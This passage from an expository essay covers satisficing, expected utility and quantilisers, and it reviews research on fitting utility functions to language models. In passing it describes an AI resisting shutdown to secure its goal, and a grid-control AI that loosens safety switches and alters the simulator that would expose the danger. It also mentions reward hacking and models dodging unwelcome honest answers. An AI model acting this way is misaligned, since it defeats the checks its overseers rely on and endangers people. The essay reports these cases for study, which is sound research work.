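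Independence then lets us replace tap water with that 60 per cent chance of spring water in any gamble, so an even chance of tap water or nothing is as good to her as a 30 per cent chance of spring water. We can reduce every gamble to a single chance of the best outcome in this way, and she prefers whichever gamble gives her the highest chance. Multiplying that chance by 10 gives the gamble's expected utility. The values of 10 for spring water and 0 for nothing are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale gives to freezing and boiling, but her preferences fix the values in between.

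Expected utility can differ from the expected amount of something. Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, describe a choice between two ways of solving a puzzle. One certainly takes 55 moves. The other takes 10 or 90 moves, depending on the toss of a coin, which is an average of 50. Someone who wants the lowest average would toss the coin. But a cautious person might give the three lengths these utilities:

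- 10 moves: 1
- 55 moves: 0.6
- 90 moves: 0

The coin toss then has an expected utility of only 0.5, so she takes the sure 55 moves, which Hansson and Mayer describe as "good enough" for her. Someone desperate for a short solution might give 55 moves a utility of 0.1, and so take the coin toss. A person can therefore call an option good enough and still be maximising expected utility, because she would rather not risk losing that option.

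### Three ways to want enough

People who really do want only a certain amount are more complicated. Suppose that three people each need 10, and let *v* be the amount that each of them ends up with:

- A debtor owes 10. Every payment reduces the debt, and money beyond 10 is no use to him. He maximises the expected value of min(*v*, 10).
- A traveller needs 10 for a ticket home and can do nothing with less. She maximises her chance of getting at least 10.
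- A stallholder needs to make 10 a day on average. She accepts any gamble with an expected value of at least 10, and if there isn't one, she takes the gamble with the highest expected value.

Without risk, the debtor and the stallholder would choose as Sam did, accepting anything that reached the threshold and otherwise taking the most they could get. The traveller would do the same if any option reached 10. If none did, she would not care whether she got 9 or 2.

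They come apart when some of the options are gambles:

| Option | Expected value of min(*v*, 10) | Chance of at least 10 | Expected value of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| An even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| An even chance of 24 or 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 12 |

If the choice is between a sure 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0, the debtor takes the 9 and the traveller gambles. The stallholder also takes the 9, because neither option averages 10 and the 9 is closer. If the gamble's prize rises from 10 to 24, the debtor still takes the 9, since he has no use for the extra money. But the stallholder now gambles, because that option averages 12.

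### Which of them maximise expected utility?

The debtor maximises expected utility, with the same capped utility function that described Sam's choices without risk. The traveller does too if we give every amount of at least 10 a utility of 1 and every smaller amount 0, because the expected utility of a gamble is then her chance of getting home.

The stallholder does not, because she breaks independence. A sure 12 and a sure 10 are both acceptable to her, so she is indifferent between them. Now mix each of them half and half with 6:

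- 12 or 6: (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 6) = 9
- 10 or 6: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 6) = 8

Neither average reaches 10, so she prefers the first gamble, which has the higher average. But independence implies that she should be indifferent between the two gambles. No choice of utilities can represent these preferences, because if she is indifferent between 12 and 10, they must have the same utility, and then the two gambles must have the same expected utility.

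The debtor and the stallholder differ only in when they apply the cap. He caps each outcome at 10 and then averages, while she averages first and then caps the result. Her preferences are still complete and transitive, and we can represent them by giving each *gamble* the number min(expected value of *v*, 10). Her choices from menus of gambles would therefore pass Sen's tests, alpha and beta. So choices can fit a utility function over gambles without fitting expected utility.

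A small change to the traveller's preferences would break continuity instead. Suppose that she would rather be stranded with 9 than with nothing, but that this matters to her only when two options give her the same chance of a ticket. She prefers 10 to 9, and 9 to 0. But no gamble between 10 and 0 is exactly as good to her as the 9, because she would give up the 9 for even a one-in-a-million chance of the ticket. (Whether people like her and the stallholder *ought* to change their preferences is a separate question.)

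### The drive for certainty

A capped utility function might seem a good way to stop an artificial agent from going too far. An agent that gains nothing from having more than 10 has no reason to pursue 1,000. It does, however, have a reason to make sure of the 10. If failure leaves it with nothing, then:

- a 0.99 chance of success has an expected utility of 9.9
- a 0.999 chance of success has an expected utility of 9.99

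The agent prefers a 0.999 chance of getting 10 to a 0.99 chance, and if its utility function counts nothing else, it will do whatever it takes to gain the extra 0.09 in expected utility. Raising the chance to 0.9999 would then gain another 0.009. Each improvement is worth less than the one before, but it is always worth something.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system with the goal of making at least a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made them. It might have miscounted, or its sensors might be faulty, so it could always slightly improve its chances of having met the goal by making more. It would also have a motive to stop people switching it off before it was sure.

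People rarely behave like this, because they care about other things too. A woman who leaves home early has a 99 per cent chance of catching her train. She could raise this to 99.9 per cent by sleeping at the station, but her utility function also includes her comfort, and the slightly better chance isn't worth a night on a bench. The cap is therefore dangerous only when the utility function leaves out most of what the agent's actions affect, but nobody knows how to write down everything that matters.

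In many cases, the stallholder's rule gives her no reason to seek near-certainty. If success brings 12 and failure nothing, chances of 0.99 and 0.999 give averages of 11.88 and 11.988. Both are above 10, so she doesn't care which she gets. But her rule also leaves her indifferent between a modest plan and an extreme one that brings in a million. An artificial agent that followed the rule might therefore do something extreme, depending on how it chose among the acceptable plans.

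### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed making that choice with a *quantiliser* instead of a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those human traders might take, each with the probability that a trader would take it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

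Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary actions, all equally likely, and *q* is 0.1. The quantiliser picks one of the best 100 at random, so the probability of each of those rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can also rise by at most a factor of 1/*q*.

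For example, suppose one of the 1,000 actions would do 500 units of harm and the others none. A trader choosing in the ordinary way causes an expected harm of 0.5. If the harmful action is in the top tenth, the quantiliser causes an expected harm of 5. If the harmful action has the highest expected utility, a maximiser is certain to take it and causes a harm of 500. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is harmful.

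A quantiliser has no utility function of the kind that fits Colin or Sam, because what it will accept depends on what else is available. With ten equally likely actions and *q* at 0.2, it picks one of the best two. If we remove the worst five, the top fifth contains only the best action. The quantiliser may therefore choose the second-best action from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates alpha, as Viktor's choices between flats did.

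The bound is also limited to a single choice, so the risk can multiply if an agent quantilises every day. If a disaster requires one particular action on each of three days, then with *q* at 0.1 it could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it would be without quantilising.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but raises several difficulties. Someone has to supply the trusted collection of actions and estimate how harmful it is. Lowering *q* will seem to improve the results, perhaps until a sudden failure. A quantiliser that builds other agents also has no particular reason to make them quantilisers.

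The trusted collection is essential because the random choice is safe only if most of the actions in the collection are safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers in its analysis of power-seeking, and considers one that starts from all available options with equal probability. The factor of 1/*q* still holds for such an agent, but it offers little protection if many of the available options are dangerous.

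Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies a further limit. He divides an action's true value into a stated score and an unstated part, and assumes that the unstated part is not too bad *on average* across human demonstrations. If the unstated part can only be harmful, or if its benefits are bounded, the quantiliser has the best guarantee of any strategy. If it can be hugely beneficial, the guarantee disappears, because the average might look harmless only because wonderful actions offset terrible ones, and the terrible ones could have the highest stated scores.

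### Do softer ways of choosing work?

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated score that was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. They learned to imitate the human demonstrations that had the highest stated scores. A program that simply maximised the score found a loophole every time:

- A car that scored for being further to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
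- A hopping robot that scored for leaning forward fell over.
- A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce indefinitely.

The quantilisers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks by the designer's standard. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the strictest quantiliser, with *q* at 0.01, did much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball, the only one of these tasks to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs could only approximate a true quantiliser, since they had a limited number of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, has called training a quantiliser an open problem.

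*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for a compromise between imitating and maximising. In its example, an AI system writes software for an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages. Most outages happen because safety switches cut the power, so the system loosens the switches, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. A system that acted at random would probably do no harm, because causing such a disaster takes skill.

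They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable maximiser of a fixed score will bring about a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They then consider an agent that maximises

λ × (expected score) − (distance from a baseline way of behaving)

where λ sets how hard the agent pursues the score. They prove that even if the designers can supply very little information, there is some score and some λ with which the agent does better than the baseline. This does not tell a designer which λ to use. The theorem about catastrophe also relies on strong assumptions, for instance that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most about very similar ones.

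Engineers already use a related method called *best-of-N*. One program generates N possible actions or answers, a second scores them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. This makes any particular action at most N times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, so for one choice best-of-N has the same bound on harm as a quantiliser with *q* equal to 1/N. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as N grows, the true quality of a language model's answers can fall even as their scores keep rising. A softer rule avoided the decline when its strength was set correctly.

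In a paper on how best-of-N can go wrong in robotics, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 60 simulated robot tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching an obstacle or a human hand. They deliberately introduced errors into the scoring program, so that it either used the wrong positions for objects or predicted too weak or too strong a response from the robot's arm.

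Choosing the best of 75 actions instead of taking the first one raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent on average. With accurate scores, the share rose to 49.8 per cent. In some groups of tasks, however, choosing from more actions made safe completion less common. In the hardest tasks involving people, when the scoring program overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as the number of actions rose from 30 to 75.

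The softer rule picks at random from the 75 actions, but with much higher probabilities for those with higher scores. It is not quite a quantiliser, since even the lowest-scoring action has some chance, but it limits the influence of any single mistaken score in a similar way:

| Error in the scoring program | Safe completion, always the top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, always the top score | Violations, softer rule |
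|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects in the wrong place | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are modest, and each figure for safe completion has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The results for the softer rule come from a different setting for each error, and Khattar and colleagues found no single setting that was best throughout. When the choice was too random, the robots lost most of the benefit of having scores.

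### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum with an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable averages that can cover several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

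Suppose an agent has to collect exactly 10 units on average. It may first choose any action, perhaps one with few side effects. If that action would bring in at least 14 units on average, the agent finds a second that would bring in at most 6, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The average is then (0.5 × 14) + (0.5 × 6) = 10. After each step, the agent works out what it must aim for next to keep the overall average at 10. If its model of the world is accurate and the overall target is achievable, the agent is certain to meet it.

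An agent that aspires only to get *at least* 10 on average is like the stallholder. If it also has an upper limit on that average, it would turn down both a sure 0 and a sure 20 but accept a coin toss between them. Under the independence axiom, a gamble can never be better than both of its possible results, so this agent does not maximise expected utility either.

It also has no desire for certainty, since an even chance of 0 or 20 meets its target as well as a sure 10. This is a serious drawback for someone who needs the 10. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's freedom of choice to favour actions with less variable results, or actions close to what people normally do. They advise against *maximising* any of these safety measures, because that could cause new problems. Their experiments measured how much computation the method needs, so they are not evidence that it makes agents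 safer.

*Aspiration based q learning* describes a two-month project, supervised by one of the same researchers, in which agents learned by trial and error to reach a target average. Early results were promising when the agents chose repeatedly between a few options with uncertain rewards, like a row of slot machines, but the method worked less well in more complex settings.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies another learner with a target, which Herbert Simon would have called an aspiration level. The learner scores each action by multiplying two numbers: the share of past attempts that used the action, and how far the action's results are above or below the target. Suppose it has used one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. If both fall short of the target by 2, their scores are −1.6 and −0.4, so it tries the less familiar one. If both exceed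 the target by 2, the scores are 1.6 and 0.4, so it stays with the familiar one. It therefore explores only while its results fall short of the target. If the target is too high to reach, the learner never settles on an action, so it needs some way to lower the target.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports that language model answers above a certain harmlessness score were usually harmless, and proposes accepting any answer that passes this threshold instead of looking for the highest score. How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are. Khattar and colleagues tried a similar filter on their robots, keeping only the actions that the scoring program predicted to be safe and then choosing the most productive. When the program was wrong about where objects were, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidate actions to 161 with 75. The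 larger set contained more dangerous actions that looked safe and scored well.

Telling a system to stay near a target may not be enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave this task to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which much stronger models have since replaced. In the simplest version, a model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity close to a set level for 100 steps. Consuming more earned a small reward, but if the quantity moved too far above or below the level, the model received a penalty ten times the size of the gap. The models could see these results after every step.

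In some runs the models succeeded throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to consume more and more, far beyond the target. A maximiser of the stated rewards would have kept to the target, because overshooting lost far more reward than it gained. In versions with two quantities to balance, the models sometimes pursued one and ignored the other. The researchers ran each test only ten times per model and identified these patterns partly by reading the logs, so the results do not show how often newer systems would fail.

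## Does fitting a utility function show that an agent wants the best?

Farah and Omar always choose lentils over cheese and cheese over lamb. Farah thinks lentils do animals the least harm and lamb the most, and she wants whichever dish is best. Omar has no opinion about which is best, but he likes the taste of lentils most and the taste of lamb least. A utility function that assigns 3 to lentils, 2 to cheese and 1 to lamb fits both people's choices.

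What we can learn about an agent from a fitted utility function depends partly on what a utility function is. Some economists and philosophers regard it as a summary of the agent's choices, while others think it describes the states of mind that cause those choices.

### A summary of choices

According to revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, preferring tea to coffee just means choosing tea when both are available. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who devised the model of temptation by cake, defended a strict version of this view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2012) explain in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that Gul and Pesendorfer regard choices as the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and two theories as equivalent if they imply the same choices. On this view, economists have nothing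 further to ask about whether a diner gave in to the cake or decided that resisting it wasn't worth the effort.

Critics object that we cannot infer people's preferences from their choices unless we know what they believe. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio, but he wrongly believes it is closed.

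Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases show only that we must mention beliefs when we describe the options. Tony chose from the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio was not among them. If we describe his options as he saw them, his preferences can still be nothing more than patterns in what he does or would choose. Economists can then predict choices without a theory of what produces them, and apply the same model to a person, a committee or a machine.

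Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that a pattern of choices can explain the choices that make it up, because an explanation can work by unifying many facts and need not identify a cause. For example, a single ranking might account for a thousand of Omar's lunches. But if this is all a utility function does, Farah and Omar simply have the same preferences among these dishes, and the utility function they share doesn't explain why.

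### A description of states of mind

Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them. Likewise, even if choices were an economist's only evidence, they could still be evidence of the preferences that caused them.

Dietrich and List mainly argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions require beliefs and preferences, so we should believe in those too, unless we have special reasons to doubt the theories. An opponent might find such a reason in the Dutch experiment on budgets, where a utility function exactly fitted the choices of fewer than a quarter of the participants. Dietrich and List can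 reply that physicists also simplify planets and volcanoes without doubting that they exist.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the mental reading in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He argues that economists treat preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". Preferences are comparative because they rank options, subjective because they depend on how the person understands those options, and total because they include everything that influences the person's choice apart from beliefs and the limits on what the person can do.

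Hausman points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter cares who wins an election, although she chooses only how to vote. To predict her vote when new candidates stand, we need to know which results she prefers, and her past votes are useful only as evidence of that. A revealed preference theorist could appeal to what she *would* choose if the result were up to her. Hausman replies that being disposed to choose something if she believed she had the choice is already a state of mind.

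The mental reading is more plausible than the behavioural one for human beings, but it doesn't imply that they want the best. Dietrich and List count a state of mind as a preference if its role is to direct the agent's actions, and Colin's craving for whisky does that. Hausman allows a total ranking to rest on a whim and denies that preferring something means believing it would make one better off. A utility function could therefore describe the real causes of Farah's and Omar's choices, even though Farah acts on a moral opinion and Omar on a taste.

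### What a representation theorem leaves open

A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, a particular kind of function fits them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does this for preferences about gambles, and other theorems derive both a person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences. None of them shows that the function it provides is the only way to describe her.

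Lyle Zynda made this point about belief in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000). Consider the thirsty walker again, who goes to the tap because its expected utility is 6 and the spring's is only 5. We assumed that her degrees of belief were probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that they run from 1 to 10, so that a probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1. Her belief that the spring is flowing then has a strength of 5.5, and so does her belief that it is dry. She is certain about the tap, so that belief has a strength of 10. Suppose also that she subtracts 1 from each strength before multiplying it by the utility:

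- Spring: (4.5 × 10) + (4.5 × 0) = 45
- Tap: 9 × 6 = 54

Both totals are nine times what they were before, as the total for any other gamble would be, so she makes the same choices. But her degrees of belief in the two possibilities at the spring now add up to 11, which is more than certainty, so they are no longer probabilities. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg developed this kind of objection in 2011, arguing that we cannot use representation theorems to find out what an agent's beliefs and desires really are.

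One could reply that these are two notations for the same state of mind, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dietrich and List distinguish uncertainty where the evidence fails to settle a question that has an answer from uncertainty where there is no answer to find. Perhaps nothing in the walker's mind makes one scale correct and the other wrong, but there is clearly a real difference between Farah and Omar.

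New facts about the food might not reveal that Farah and Omar choose for different reasons. If the waiter mentions that the lentils contain lamb stock, both may switch to cheese, Farah because of the harm and Omar because of the taste. In the standard model, news like this changes the probabilities of the outcomes but not their utilities. To tell Farah and Omar apart, we would have to change their views about what is good. If a philosopher convinced them both that animal suffering doesn't matter, Farah's choices might change but Omar's would not. An economist would record this as a change in Farah's utility function, but couldn't explain the change from the function itself.

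*Private and Public Preferences* gives a political example of the same gap between choices and motives. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather join than not, but he may not want a new government. He may only think it is dangerous to stay out.

### The second-largest slice of cake

Amartya Sen described a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If slices of sizes 1 and 2 are left, he takes the 1. If there is also a slice of size 3, he takes the 2. He chooses the 2 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, so he violates alpha and seems to have no utility function.

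He is only being polite, however. He likes cake but doesn't want to take the largest slice. Suppose that each slice is worth its size to him, minus 3 if it is the largest on the plate:

| Slice | Utility when 1 and 2 are left | Utility when 1, 2 and 3 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Not available | 3 − 3 = 0 |

He now takes the slice with the highest utility each time. The inconsistency disappears because "the 2, when it is the largest" and "the 2, when there is a larger one" count as different outcomes, as they did for the professor who would not take the last mango.

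But this method can make anyone's choices fit a utility function. Alpha and beta apply only when the *same* option appears on different menus. If we include the menu in the description of each outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so no choice can violate either condition. We can then assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person did in each situation and 0 to everything else. Everybody maximises such a function, but it predicts nothing, because we can write it down only after seeing what they do.

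John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. Caring about cowardice is reasonable, so staying home after turning down the mountains can count as a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. Maurice's preferences then no longer form a cycle.

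Broome's rule also handles the polite guest well, since it is reasonable to care about not being greedy. Another guest might take the larger of two slices if the number of candles on the table is even, and the smaller if it is odd. The candles give him no reason to prefer either slice, so Broome would not let us use them to distinguish the outcomes, and his choices remain inconsistent.

This verdict seems right if we are asking whether the guest is rational. It is less helpful if we want to know what moves him, because he may care about the candles a great deal, however absurdly. We could instead distinguish outcomes whenever the agent cares about the difference, but then we need to know what he cares about before we can find his utility function. Broome's rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, so under either rule we can't find the utility function from the agent's choices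 alone.

### Commitment

Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that people sometimes act against their own preferences. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when the second takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

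Sen thinks this answer is fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple from *sympathy*, meaning that the other's pleasure would have pleased him too. But he might have chosen it from *commitment*, because he thought it wrong to take the larger apple even though he would have enjoyed it more. In that case, he would have taken the small apple without preferring it.

Hausman replies that preferences, as economists use the term, already include every consideration that influences a choice. The boy's sense of fairness is one such consideration, so all things considered he prefers to take the small apple when the choice is his. He prefers the large one only in a partial ranking based on taste.

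This is a sensible way to use the word, but it means that "people do what they prefer" no longer implies that they do what they judge best. Hannah watches another episode while thinking that she should go to bed. If her preferences determine her choice, her total ranking must include the pull of the episode, and so it differs from her judgement. If her ranking is simply her judgement, it does not determine her choice. Hausman regards the link between preference and choice as an idealisation, and accepts that the standard model is uninformative about how desire, intention and self-command interact.

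Sen's boy isn't necessarily a counterexample to the optimising assumption. He may think taking the small apple is best overall, and want to take it for that reason. If so, he gives up some pleasure but acts on an optimising desire.

### Utility functions for language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

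A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a fixed average μ, with a spread that its variance σ² measures. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Here Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The other 16 per cent counts as noise.

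The fit improved as models became more capable. If a model answered at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it chose A over B, B over C and C over A. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Their fitted utilities for gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

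Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems that increasingly guide their decisions. They also estimated the utilities from the models' internal activity, a kind of evidence that economists usually lack. This shows that the models contain information about the utilities, but not that this information causes their choices.

The researchers found that the utilities they fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet they note that it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Either the denial is insincere or, as with Colin and his whisky, the ranking that fits the agent's choices is not one it would endorse.

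A utility function can fit an agent's answers well even if those answers don't express desires. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas and the populations of American cities. Their statistical method used a single ordering to describe one model's answers about cities, but this doesn't show that the model, Gemma 4, wants cities to be large.

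### Do the answers fit one ranking?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed on a given comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

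Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent, and the highest was 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. More capable models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 74.3 per cent.

The test is strict, because one different answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure. The models' choices followed the ladders closely overall, and a simple statistical model based on the steps could predict choices that were not used to fit it. Ajayi and colleagues have shown that choices can be predicted well despite many local inconsistencies, but they have not shown that the models have no preferences.

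Chawla and colleagues think that some inconsistencies come from mixing several consistent rankings. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of these:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but the combined results form a cycle, as votes in an election can. In nearly all their tests, the inconsistencies were too systematic to be noise around one ranking, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better. They stress that the models behave only *as if* they had several rankings. Fitting some models' answers about city populations also took several rankings, presumably because those models were confused about the facts, not because they had conflicting desires.

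Numerical answers raise a similar problem. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, it should also estimate that she would pay $6 to exchange the pen for the mug. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested answers of this kind and concluded that no single utility function summarises them faithfully. The answers were about a person's preferences, not the model's own.

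The way researchers ask a question can also create an apparent preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether a model treats two labels for the same option alike. If options A and B are identical, the model should choose each half the time. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values gave stable results or depended on the survey's design, and found significant limitations.

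### From answers to actions

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they seemed to prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high and sometimes low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the offers. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the outcome the model preferred won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better,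 since entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that a ranking of answers need not act as an incentive. It does not quite show that the models lacked the desires, because they may not have believed in the sponsor. They did respond when the sponsor would fund something harmful, and their entries then won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. They may have been trying to prevent the harm, or the harmful text may have disrupted their writing.

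Other results are mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent difference between the predicted and actual choices was in how much money the models earned for themselves.

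Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose. The models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues. This need not conflict with the ladder results, since a model can have few cycles among unrelated options and still respond unevenly to small improvements in one of them.

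Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another. A model that takes the shorter list of words might judge it the better option, or it might have a tendency more like Omar's taste for lentils. A researcher could test this by arguing to the model that sorting the longer list would be better, then offering the choice again. If the model agreed but still took the shorter list, its choice would not follow its stated judgement. The researcher would then have to decide whether that statement expressed a judgement or was only the kind of answer the model had learned to give.

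## Does the risk of exploitation force agents to become utility maximisers?

The language models in these experiments contradicted themselves fairly often. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect more capable agents to stop doing so, because others could exploit the contradictions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences break one of the conditions of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
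2. A capable agent will not accept sure losses.
3. So a capable agent will meet the conditions, and will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces this argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro and distinguishes it from one that philosophers use. Philosophers usually conclude that agents *ought* to meet the conditions, whereas writers on AI safety conclude that advanced agents *will*. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Capable agents might ignore a requirement of rationality because it makes no practical difference, and designers might build agents that meet a condition rationality does not require.

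Thornley's title refers to a habit of citing theorems to support the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not losses. To support the premise, we need actual series of trades, known as money pumps, which work only if we make assumptions about how the agent chooses.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The original money pump comes from a paper Donald Davidson wrote with two colleagues, as Levy (2014) notes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers being an associate professor at $5,500 to being an assistant professor, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. But she prefers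 the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, so after three swaps she has her original offer back and $60 less.

She can avoid this if she knows which swaps are coming. She can see that accepting the second swap would lead her to accept the third, and so to pay for the job she started with. She therefore accepts only the first swap and keeps the assistant professorship.

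Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The dean now makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

- Pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
- Swap it for the associate professorship.
- Swap it for the assistant professorship.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. But she knows that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would choose the associate one. So when the dean makes his first offer, she expects to end up as an associate professor if she refuses. She would rather pay $20 and be a full professor, so she pays for a post she already has.

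Gustafsson calls this a *forcing* money pump because the agent's preferences require her to go along with it at every step. It is a strong argument against circular preferences. But none of the five people we compared earlier has circular preferences when choosing between two options at a time.

### Swaps that nobody has to accept

Ines is happy with any restaurant within 2 marks of the best one available. She has a voucher for the restaurant she marks 10, and a dealer offers her three trades:

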